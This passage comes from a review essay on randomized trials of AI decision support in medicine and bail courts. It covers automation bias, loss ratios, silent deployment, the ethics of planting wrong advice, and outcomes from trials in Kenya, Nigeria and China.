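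Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases had flawed recommendations, so if scores on the rest were unaffected, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

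The trial randomized the errors in the AI's advice, but every physician had taken the training course. Without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the damage from those errors. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show that half-wrong advice was worse than none.

In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 physicians had training in AI, and the trial randomized only their access to a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 physicians, had no such training requirement and found that access to GPT-4 made almost no difference. The Pakistan trial is sometimes taken as evidence for training, but it had no untrained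 group.

The physicians, cases and models all differed between the trials, so the training may not explain the difference in results. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians without AI scored more than 30 points higher than those in Pakistan, which left much less room for improvement. To isolate the effect of the training, a trial would have to randomize both the course and the model. None of these trials did so, although one may exist elsewhere.

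A later trial came closer by randomizing what trained physicians learned about the AI's reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). The benchmark accuracy could correct a physician's beliefs about AI, while the traffic light made each answer easier to check. Because the same physicians received both, the trial cannot separate the effect of familiarity with AI from that of easier checking.

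Outside medicine, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. Its researchers do not expect two hours to produce stable expertise. They recommend measuring pupils' behavior as well as their self-reports, which seems wise for doctors too.

### Does AI level skills or widen gaps?

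Many experiments suggest that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. Otis and colleagues found this pattern throughout earlier experiments with writing, consulting and customer support. In Merali's experiment, slower translators saved more time than faster ones. At Alibaba, the assistant lowered the best agents' customer ratings. In the Kenyan trial, however, the gap between stronger and weaker businesses grew.

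Otis and colleagues think the type of task explains the difference. In a narrow task, such as answering a customer's question, the AI's suggestions are mostly good or mostly bad, so the user has little to choose between. A business owner gets advice on everything from prices to chicken feed and must pick the few ideas that suit the business. Weak users gain from a good draft in a narrow task, but may do worse when they have to choose from a long list of advice.

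Another possible explanation is that some AI output is harder to check. A customer-service agent can read a draft reply in seconds, but a business owner may learn that a discount was a mistake only after weeks of lost revenue. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that juniors and non-specialists agree more often with wrong output. If so, output that is hard to check would do the most harm to the people who are worst at checking it.

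The existing studies cannot separate these explanations, because tasks with many options also tend to be hard to check. The experiment by Bean and colleagues gives some support to the first. Its participants could have looked up a suggested condition in a few minutes, yet they chose among the suggestions little better than chance. But the illness was imaginary and they earned £2.25 each, so even a few minutes of checking may have seemed too much effort.

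Levelling can also hide users' inability to judge the AI's advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), the medical students who did worst at baseline gained most from a chatbot, yet they could not tell its helpful advice from its harmful advice. Such students would catch up with their classmates while the AI was right and fall behind again when it was wrong. A trial would miss this if it reported only their average gain or used an unusually accurate model.

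A trial could test the two explanations by stratifying business owners by past performance and giving them the same AI under different conditions. Some would receive one recommended change at a time and others five. Separately, some would get help to try a change on a small scale first, for instance by cutting the price of one product for a week. If the gap between strong and weak businesses widens because of the number of options, a single recommendation should shrink it. If it widens because recommendations are hard to check, the small-scale test should shrink it. The help would have to make checking much easier, though, because in the model by Huang and colleagues a modest improvement helps only strong checkers and so widens the gap.

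As with the subsidized test, the researchers would also need to offer the cheap trial runs to some owners who have no AI. They would then estimate how much the trial runs change the gap between two effects. With groups of equal size, they would need about 2,500 owners, roughly four times as many as in the Kenyan trial, to match its precision.

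## Downstream loss: who bears it and what may be randomized

Downstream loss, the harm from a wrong decision, varies in who bears it and in other ways. A business owner who cuts prices on bad advice loses their own money, but when a doctor acts on bad advice, most of the loss falls on the patient.

Losses differ in size, from a wasted afternoon to a death. They can also be asymmetric, meaning that one kind of mistake is worse than its opposite. Missing a melanoma can kill, while removing a harmless mole leaves a scar. People can undo some losses but not others. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund can pay it a week later, but a surgeon can't put back a healthy kidney. A late check on the AI's advice therefore helps the person affected only if the loss can be undone.

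### The same errors under two loss ratios

Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, see clinicians who use one of two AI tools. The loss ratio, r, is the number of needless treatments that would be as bad as one missed illness. If a needless treatment counts as a loss of 1, the total loss is the number of needless treatments plus r times the number of missed illnesses.

| | Missed illnesses | Needless treatments | All errors | Total loss, r = 2 | Total loss, r = 10 |
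|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 10 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 190 |
| Tool B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 320 |

Tool B makes half as many errors as Tool A and is better if a missed illness is twice as bad as a needless treatment. Tool A is better if a missed illness is ten times as bad, and the two tools are equal at a ratio of 3.5. Counting errors equally implies a ratio of 1, so researchers who report only accuracy have chosen a loss ratio without saying so. The right ratio depends on how people value the two harms, so the data can't determine it. But researchers can fix a ratio before they see the results and report the ratio at which the ranking would flip.

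The loss ratio r also affects whether advice changes a decision. If a person has a probability p of being ill, treating them carries an expected loss of 1 − p, and not treating them carries an expected loss of p·r. Treatment is therefore better when p is above 1/(1 + r), which is 33% at a ratio of 2 and 9% at a ratio of 10. If the AI raises a doctor's estimate from 5% to 20%, a doctor who minimizes expected loss will switch to treating at a ratio of 10 but not at a ratio of 2.

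### What a bonus changes

Laboratory experiments usually raise the stakes by paying people more for right answers, as some of the experiments on checking did. This changes what the decision-maker loses by a mistake, but there is no recipient who could also lose. In the model by Huang and colleagues, only the worker's own loss affects what the worker does. A bonus experiment may therefore help predict what doctors would do if their own pay depended on the result, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they take more care when the patient has more to lose. An experiment could come closer to testing that by making a second participant lose money whenever the decision-maker is wrong.

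*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) changed both the money at stake and the story participants were told. The 52 participants looked at X-rays of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease, defined as having at least two symptoms from a list. They judged 40 images alone, then the same images in a different order with an AI's recommendations, of which 28 were right and 12 wrong.

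In the low-stakes arm, the disease was mild and its treatment safe. Participants expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes arm, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive and the screen displayed a warning. The bonus was £4.50 and would shrink if accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson expected higher stakes to make people think harder and so rely on the AI more sensibly.

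| Prediction for the raised-stakes arm | Result with AI support |
|---|---|
| More accurate diagnoses | No significant difference |
| Less over-reliance | More over-reliance |
| More time per diagnosis | More time, by 0.44 standard deviations |
| Less trust in the AI | No significant difference |

The rise in over-reliance was barely statistically significant in a small sample, so it may not replicate. Its cause is also unclear. Participants in both arms gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so there is no sign that the story and the money made it feel more important. The arms also differed in difficulty, because the raised-stakes arm had to reach 90% to keep the full bonus and the AI was right on only 70% of the images. That difficulty might have had an effect even with the same sum at stake.

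Johnson also reports that, under raised stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took. The estimates don't quite support this. When a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong, taking one standard deviation longer multiplied the odds of keeping the right answer by about 3.1 in the low-stakes arm. In the raised-stakes arm, the figure was 3.1 × 0.32, or about 1, which means no change in the odds. Extra time seems not to have helped under raised stakes, which is less alarming than if it had increased deference. Participants also chose how long to take, so time was not randomized.

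In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. People who check a maze carefully can see that a route is wrong, but checking an ambiguous X-ray carefully may leave them less sure of themselves. So higher stakes may make people try harder on every task but improve their decisions only where checking can reveal errors. Downstream loss would then interact with the difficulty of verification, but neither experiment varied both.

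### A risk score in a courtroom

A trial can randomize the advice without changing the real losses, then weigh the errors afterwards. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and describe the method in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person can go free on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must first deposit cash bail. Mistakes in either direction can be serious, because someone on a signature bond may commit a crime and someone who can't afford bail may sit in jail for no good reason.

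The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. It scores the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The assessment is far simpler than a language model, but it is also decision support because the judge could ignore it. Court staff calculated the scores for every case and gave the judge a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Wang and Baiocchi use the term "silent deployment" for running a tool without showing its advice. This lets researchers see where the judge and the tool disagreed even in the comparison arm.

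#### The outcome nobody sees

Each arrested person has two potential outcomes: what they would do on a signature bond and what they would do under cash bail. Researchers see only the one that follows from the judge's decision. If someone given cash bail commits no crime, the bail may have prevented one or may have been needless. Imai and colleagues sort people into three types by their pair of potential outcomes:

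| Type | New crime on a signature bond | New crime under cash bail | What bail achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Nothing, at a cost to the person |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Prevents the crime |
| Risky | Yes | Yes | Fails to prevent the crime |

This leaves out people who would offend only if they had to pay bail, for instance because paying left them short of money. To estimate how common each type is, Imai and colleagues also assume that their records cover everything that influenced both the judge and the arrested person's later behaviour. That is doubtful, because the judge also read a police statement and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. They relaxed the assumption to varying degrees and got largely similar results, though with much more uncertainty for women.

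They then weigh the errors. In their scoring, bail is worth 1 + c₀ more than a signature bond in a preventable case, where c₀ is the cost of the crime or missed court date. It is worth c₁ less in a safe case, where c₁ is the cost of needless harshness, and makes no difference in a risky one. Bail is therefore the better decision when

(chance of preventable) × (1 + c₀) > (chance of safe) × c₁

For missed court dates, they estimate that 67% of people are safe, 13% are preventable with a small or large bail, and 20% are risky. With c₁ set to 1 and those averages, bail large enough to work is worthwhile only if the loss from a missed court date is more than about 4. The researchers do this calculation separately for each person's characteristics and conclude that the formula's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless the losses from missed court dates and new crimes are very large.

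#### Measuring a change in unseen errors

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse the same trial with fewer assumptions. They count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The expected loss is

R = (share of false negatives) + ℓ × (share of false positives)

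where ℓ is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. This is the loss ratio upside down, so r = 10 corresponds to ℓ = 0.1.

Nobody can count the false positives, but researchers can use random assignment to estimate how the score changes their number. People who would commit no crime on a signature bond make up the same share of both arms, apart from chance. Each of them either gets a signature bond, and researchers see the good result, or gets cash bail and counts as a false positive. If the score raises the number seen doing well on a signature bond by 2 in every 100 cases, it must lower the number of false positives by the same amount. Researchers have to assume that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's choice between bond and bail, which could be wrong if the score also changed other conditions of release, such as monitoring.

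The counts published by Imai and colleagues are enough for a rough calculation:

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

Total errors fell by 1.7 points, with false negatives down 1.1 and false positives down 0.7 (figures are rounded). The 95% interval for the total runs from −9.0 to +5.5, which is compatible with a useful improvement or with some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues use slightly updated data and adjust for people's characteristics. They also find no significant change in either kind of error, and describe their estimates as relatively precise. The judge paid some attention to the score, agreeing with its recommendation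 in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and 69.9% when it was not shown.

#### Would the formula do better alone?

The trial had no arm in which the formula decided, but silent deployment partly makes up for this. When the formula and the judge both chose a signature bond, the researchers know whether the person committed a crime. When the formula recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed bail, they don't know what the person would have done on a signature bond. Calculating the errors as if none of these people would have committed a crime, and then as if all of them would have, gives a range for how the formula would have compared with the judge.

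Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. Whether that makes the formula worse overall depends on ℓ. In the later version of the paper, published in *PNAS*, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge was clearly better than the formula when needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. In the earlier version, the threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. The threshold for violent crimes is probably so low because they are rare, and most people the formula would hold to prevent one would not have committed one.

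Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100. So someone who thinks a new crime is worse than needless bail can't draw a firm conclusion from these data. The researchers also used Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, to make decisions from the same information as the formula. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's, but it wasn't given what the judge heard in court, so this is weak evidence about what a current model could do with the full case.

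#### The final results

The published analyses cover only part of the trial. According to the summary of its final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the score moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. In the arm with the score, 28% of people committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other arm, which was not a significant difference. Missed court dates, violent crimes, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

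Griffin and colleagues think the score was poor at telling high risks from low ones. They also estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes. Replacing 13% with 5% in the calculation above, with the share of safe people unchanged, raises the cost at which bail becomes worthwhile from about 4 to about 12.

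In other courts, risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions, according to the research reviewed in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026).

Readers can reweight the errors of a finished trial to see which arm is better at any loss ratio. The trial can't show how the judge would behave if the losses changed, because the losses were the same in both arms.

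### Alternatives to assigning harm

Researchers could measure that response directly only by making mistakes more harmful for some people than for others. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice did not attempt this, and Luettgau and colleagues say it would have been "ethically very challenging". Instead, they had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% followed it even in the higher-stakes categories. But participants chose their own problems and steered the conversation, so the comparison shows only a correlation. People who receive drastic advice may, for instance, be more desperate for a change.

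Three designs get closer without assigning harm:

| Design | What chance decides | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sort cases by risk | Who gets the AI within each risk group | Whether risk causes any difference between groups |
| Vary liability or pay | What the decision-maker loses by a mistake | Whether they respond in the same way to the recipient's loss |
| Start with low-risk cases | Who gets the AI in those cases | Whether the results hold for high-risk cases |

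Sorting cases by risk is usually the easiest way to compare the AI's effect at different levels of downstream loss. A clinic could separate patients with a mild cough from those with signs of pneumonia, then randomize use of the AI within each group. But the serious cases may also be harder to diagnose, so a difference in the AI's effect between the groups could come from difficulty instead of loss. Matching cases on how often clinicians diagnose them correctly without AI would reduce this problem.

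A trial that varies clinicians' liability changes what they actually stand to lose. For example, a hospital might promise half its clinicians that it will pay any claim arising from AI advice they have checked. If the promise makes them less careful, patients bear any resulting harm. The other clinicians may order needless tests if they become afraid of being sued. An ethics board would have to consider both risks, and the trial should measure them.

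Starting with low-risk cases limits the harm from an unexpectedly bad tool, but success there is only mildly reassuring. If none of 300 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. That rate might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner. Silent deployment can come first, so specialists can look for dangerous advice before any clinician sees it.

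### Planting wrong advice in live use

Researchers who want to measure over-reliance in ordinary work need some of the advice to be wrong. A good model makes few mistakes, and in a clinic nobody may know for weeks which answers were wrong. Planting errors would solve both problems, because researchers would know where the errors are and could count how many users catch. Planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, but those physicians worked on written cases. On a busy ward with real patients, they might check the advice more carefully, or they might have less time to check it.

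The main objection to planting errors in the advice is that the researchers know it is wrong when they send it. Medical trials normally require equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which arm is better. The Dane County trial met this condition reasonably well, because it was unclear whether the score would help and the comparison arm was existing practice. A trial comparing two AI models can also meet it, but a trial arm with planted errors can't unless something stops the errors from reaching the recipient.

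Equipoise also depends on the loss ratio. In the earlier example, doctors who put the ratio near 3.5 could reasonably be unsure whether tool A or tool B is better. A patient who dreads a missed illness and puts the ratio at 10 has good reason to want tool A, so assigning that patient to tool B would be hard to defend. Researchers should therefore ask patients how they weigh the two errors before the trial begins.

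Intercepting planted errors before they reach patients can make them much safer. Suppose software plants a wrong dose in 500 of 10,000 recommendations, and clinicians accept 200 (40%) of the wrong doses. If a pharmacist with a list of the planted errors stops 99% of those, two patients are expected to receive a wrong dose. That might be tolerable for a slightly weak dose of an antacid but would not be for insulin, because the loss could be large and irreversible.

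With interception, the trial can still count how often clinicians accept errors, which is a process measure, but it can no longer measure how those errors affect patients. A pharmacist also can't intercept every kind of harm. Clinicians who discover the planted errors may start rejecting good advice, which may harm patients whose recommendations nobody altered.

Luettgau and colleagues used interception only to protect participants and planted no errors. They estimate that, without their filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one harmful reply. They also told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support. This is a better model for trials outside the laboratory than planting errors, which seems defensible only when interception is very reliable and any missed error would be minor.

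#### Consent

Johnson deceived participants about their bonus, paid all of them the full £4.50, then explained the deception and asked again for their consent. This was reasonable for people who stood to lose a few pounds, but a later explanation does little to help a patient who has received the wrong drug.

Clinicians could consent in advance to receiving some deliberately wrong advice over the next six months, without knowing which advice it will be. They would probably check the advice more than usual, so the trial would underestimate over-reliance. Telling them nothing would give a more realistic result but could destroy their trust in the tool and in the hospital.

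A clinician's consent does not cover the patient, who bears most of the loss. Patients can agree to take part without learning which arm they are in, which helps keep the assignment from directly affecting their behaviour. Some people, such as those in jail waiting for a bail decision, are in a poor position to refuse, so an ethics board has to judge the risks on their behalf, as Harvard University's did when it approved the Dane County trial. A board can much more easily approve a tool that the court might have adopted anyway than advice that researchers have deliberately made worse.

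#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule sets in advance what evidence of harm will end a trial early. It should weight errors by the harm they do. In the earlier example, a rule that counted every error equally would stop tool A, which makes 100 errors to tool B's 50, even if missing an illness were so harmful that tool A, which misses fewer, did less harm overall.

Testing the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If two arms are equally good and researchers test for a difference at the usual 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, they will find one about 14% of the time. Using stricter thresholds for the early tests corrects for this. Many researchers would accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, since continuing a harmful trial is usually worse than abandoning a harmless one.

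Such rules are less useful when outcomes take a long time to appear. In Dane County, the 30 months of random assignment had already ended when Imai and colleagues analysed a year of follow-up for the first cases, so a rule based on new crimes might have been triggered too late to protect anyone. A trial like that needs a faster warning sign, such as a sudden rise in cash bail for people with low risk scores.

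A trial that plants errors could have a rule to stop as soon as one reaches a patient, whether or not it causes harm. In the example with 200 accepted errors and 99% interception, the chance of at least one getting through is 87%, so the trial would probably stop before it finished. Researchers could find this out before the trial by testing the interception on made-up prescriptions.

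## Health outcomes: what trials in clinics and hospitals found

Trials that compare the best available advice with ordinary care are much easier to justify than trials that plant errors in the advice, and several have tracked patients' health outcomes. Most of these tested a tool for a single disease, but one in Kenya tested a language model that commented on almost any complaint a patient might bring to a clinic.

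### GPT-4o in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Agweyu and colleagues ran the trial between April and July 2025 at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with an AI assistant and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients.

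The assistant was part of the electronic record system and used GPT-4o to check symptoms, diagnoses and prescriptions automatically as the clinical officer typed them in. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer could read its advice, copy parts of it into the notes or ignore it. Officers in the comparison arm used the same record system with the assistant switched off. Patients did not know which arm they were in.

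The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This was a composite outcome: treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem, ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14.

Composites give researchers more events to compare, which helps when serious events are rare. But a second visit for a lingering cough counts as much as a death, so a tool that prevented a few deaths but caused more return visits would look harmful. This composite also includes some process measures, such as inappropriate prescriptions, which may not harm the patient.

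Reviewers have to decide whether each reported event fits the definition, a step called adjudication. In Kenya, two family physicians from a panel of six reviewed each event without knowing which arm the patient was in, and a third settled any disagreement that remained. Blinding keeps the reviewers' opinions of AI from affecting the count, but reviewing every event this way takes a lot of experts' time. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model for this job, which could make larger trials affordable. The model that gave the advice would be a poor adjudicator, because it might repeat its own mistakes.

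#### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison arm (2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval is compatible with a large benefit or a slight harm.

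The two results can point in opposite directions because the arms drew their patients from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at places like Zimmerman are more likely to stay ill whoever treats them, the AI arm starts at a disadvantage. These invented results show how that can reverse a comparison:

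| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 25 of 500 (5%) | 60 of 1,500 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 1,500 (2%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 55 of 2,000 (2.75%) | 65 of 2,000 (3.25%) |

The AI prevents one failure per 100 patients in each clinic, but the AI arm has a higher failure rate overall because three quarters of its patients attend the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. The Kenyan analysis did roughly that, and also allowed for some clinicians having more failures than others.

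The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (from 13 fewer to 1 more). Also adjusting for patients' characteristics and clinicians' experience moved the odds ratio slightly further, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

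The missing patients are another reason for caution. Researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the comparison arm. That is a small share of the total, but each arm had only about 100 failures, so the result could be different if those patients were doing badly.

The trial's precision was limited because Agweyu and colleagues chose the number of patients to detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%, and few medical interventions of any kind halve that rate. This is a more important reason than one they give, that failures were rarer than they anticipated, because the failure rate without AI was the 2% they had planned for.

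#### Better notes, similar treatment

The expert panel also read the notes from 2,000 consultations. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

Checks on specific decisions found much less improvement. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI arm and 79% in the comparison arm. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the AI and 5.5% without it, and they diagnosed malnutrition in young children at similar rates in both arms. The fever and malnutrition checks covered only 315 and 250 patients, so they could have missed modest improvements. The blood pressure check was less likely to, because it covered 5,582 adults. One possible explanation is that clinicians copied the AI's suggestions into their notes, which would make the notes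 look better even if patients received the same treatment.

The panel then reviewed 1,000 consultations in which the assistant had shown a red alert:

| | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
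| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |

In 716 of the 1,000 cases, the panel judged that the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice was unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, neglecting good advice was apparently a much bigger problem than over-reliance. Some of those clinicians may have had reasons missing from the record, such as a patient who could not afford the recommended drug.

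Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, excluding the cost of building the software, maintaining it and training staff. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI arm (interval $0.04 to $0.25). According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, clinicians chose cheaper antibiotics, which would explain how spending fell without a clear fall in prescribing. The saving may be due to chance, because the researchers had not planned this comparison and looked at several categories of medicine.

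### When record reviewers and treating doctors disagree

The Kenyan panel judged the quality of care from written notes, and a study in Nigeria gives reason to doubt that method. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers saw 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano. The health worker wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which one had been revised after the AI feedback.

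The study randomized only which plan the physician read first, and no patient received treatment based on the AI's advice. It was therefore not a deployment trial, and it measured no health outcomes. Its strength is that the physicians judged care plans for patients they had met.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the AI's feedback, and reported that it had helped them provide better care for 95%. The physicians who assessed the plans saw much less improvement. They found medicines missing from 38.3% of the original plans. This share fell by 2.5 percentage points with AI, but the number of tests they thought useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

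Academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients. They saw larger improvements than the treating physicians did:

| Problem in the care plan | Academic reviewers, 59 patients | Treating physicians, same 59 | Treating physicians, 450 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% before AI, down 15.8 points | 93%, down 3.6 | 64%, down 0.9 |
| Possible short-term harm | 50%, down 12.5 | 91%, down 5.0 | 52%, down 1.8 |
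| Possible long-term harm | 20%, down 8.4 | 47%, down 6.5 | 9%, down 0.9 |

All of the reductions seen by the academic reviewers are statistically significant, and none of those seen by the treating physicians are. But 59 patients are too few to establish how far the two groups differ. For errors of any kind, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a fall of 24 for the reviewers, and from a 13-point fall to a 6-point rise for the treating physicians, so the two intervals overlap. The groups almost agree on long-term harm but differ more clearly in their overall preference. The reviewers judged the AI-assisted plan to be the less harmful one 25 points more often than they chose the original, while the treating physicians had no significant preference.

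Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more about it, and the reviewers thought this more valuable than the treating physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risks. But the treating physicians had talked to the patients, and may have known that some had come about something else and were unlikely to take a daily pill.

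#### What the laboratory tests found

The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for patients with symptoms of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia. It was the dry season and only 2.6% of patients had malaria, but health workers wanted to test 54% of patients for it. The AI's feedback reduced that to 50%, while the physicians tested only 24%. For the other two conditions, the AI encouraged more testing, and nearly all of the extra tests were on patients who did not have the condition. The share of treatments that did not match the patient's condition was 7.4% before the feedback and hardly changed after it.

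In one case, the AI suggested confirming malaria with a test before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient did have malaria, so the revised plan would still have led to the right treatment, even though its reasoning was worse.

Abaluck and colleagues see the anaemia results as a sign that the AI was poor at identifying who needed a test, because only one of the 27 tests it added was positive. Their broad screening found anaemia in about 11% of patients. But if the AI had chosen patients at random, there would have been about a one in five chance of finding at most one case among 27. The physicians are an imperfect standard for comparison, since they failed to order a test for nearly all the patients with anaemia.

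The researchers then used another language model, GPT-5, to compare the AI's recommendations with the physicians' plans. The AI made almost four recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they could barely tell them apart. Giving the AI the physician's description of the symptoms only slightly improved its advice about tests, so incomplete notes explain only a small part of the unhelpful advice.

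In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in poorer countries. That conclusion is rather strong for a study that tested a prototype at two clinics and did not track patients' health. The study is more convincing as a reason for caution about measurement, and it weakens the evidence that better notes in Kenya reflected better care.

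### Kidney alerts: more care without better health

Some older decision support systems changed care substantially without improving patients' health. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common among hospital patients. A simple rule can detect it by comparing a patient's latest blood level of creatinine, a waste product, with earlier levels. Many hospitals have software that applies this rule and alerts the doctor.

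A 2021 trial by Wilson and colleagues tested such alerts on 6,030 patients in the United States. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the non-teaching hospitals, more patients died with the alerts than without them. A difference in one subgroup can arise by chance. But the alert gave no recommendations for care, and doctors with less specialist support nearby may have responded to it unhelpfully.

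Li and colleagues ran a later trial at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, China, with an alert that did suggest what to do. The software sent a message to the clinician's phone for a randomly chosen half of patients, recommending steps such as stopping drugs that damage the kidneys. The researchers analysed 2,208 patients:

| | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within two days | 61.8% | 82.6% |
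| Urine test within two days | 13.0% | 36.2% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers within three days | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| Kidney injury recorded at discharge | 27.3% | 49.9% |
| Dialysis in hospital | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| Death within 28 days | 34.0% | 35.6% |

The first four differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in dialysis and deaths could be due to chance, and kidney function did not differ significantly. The interval for deaths runs from 2.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The process measures alone would have been misleading. Perhaps the extra fluids and tests do little for kidneys that are already injured, or the alert arrives too late to help.

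*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of these alerts with 41,837 patients. The risk of death was 0.96 times as high with alerts as without (0.89 to 1.03), and Chen and colleagues consider a 10% reduction in deaths unlikely. Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to receive dialysis. It is unclear whether this reflects harm, timely treatment or a flaw in the studies, and Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of the result as very low. Alerts with care recommendations were better than alerts alone at keeping the injury from getting worse.

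Only six of those 13 studies were randomized, which matters because earlier non-randomized studies had much more encouraging results than randomized trials. Li and colleagues found that seven of the ten earlier non-randomized studies reported better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomized trials suggested less benefit and sometimes harm.

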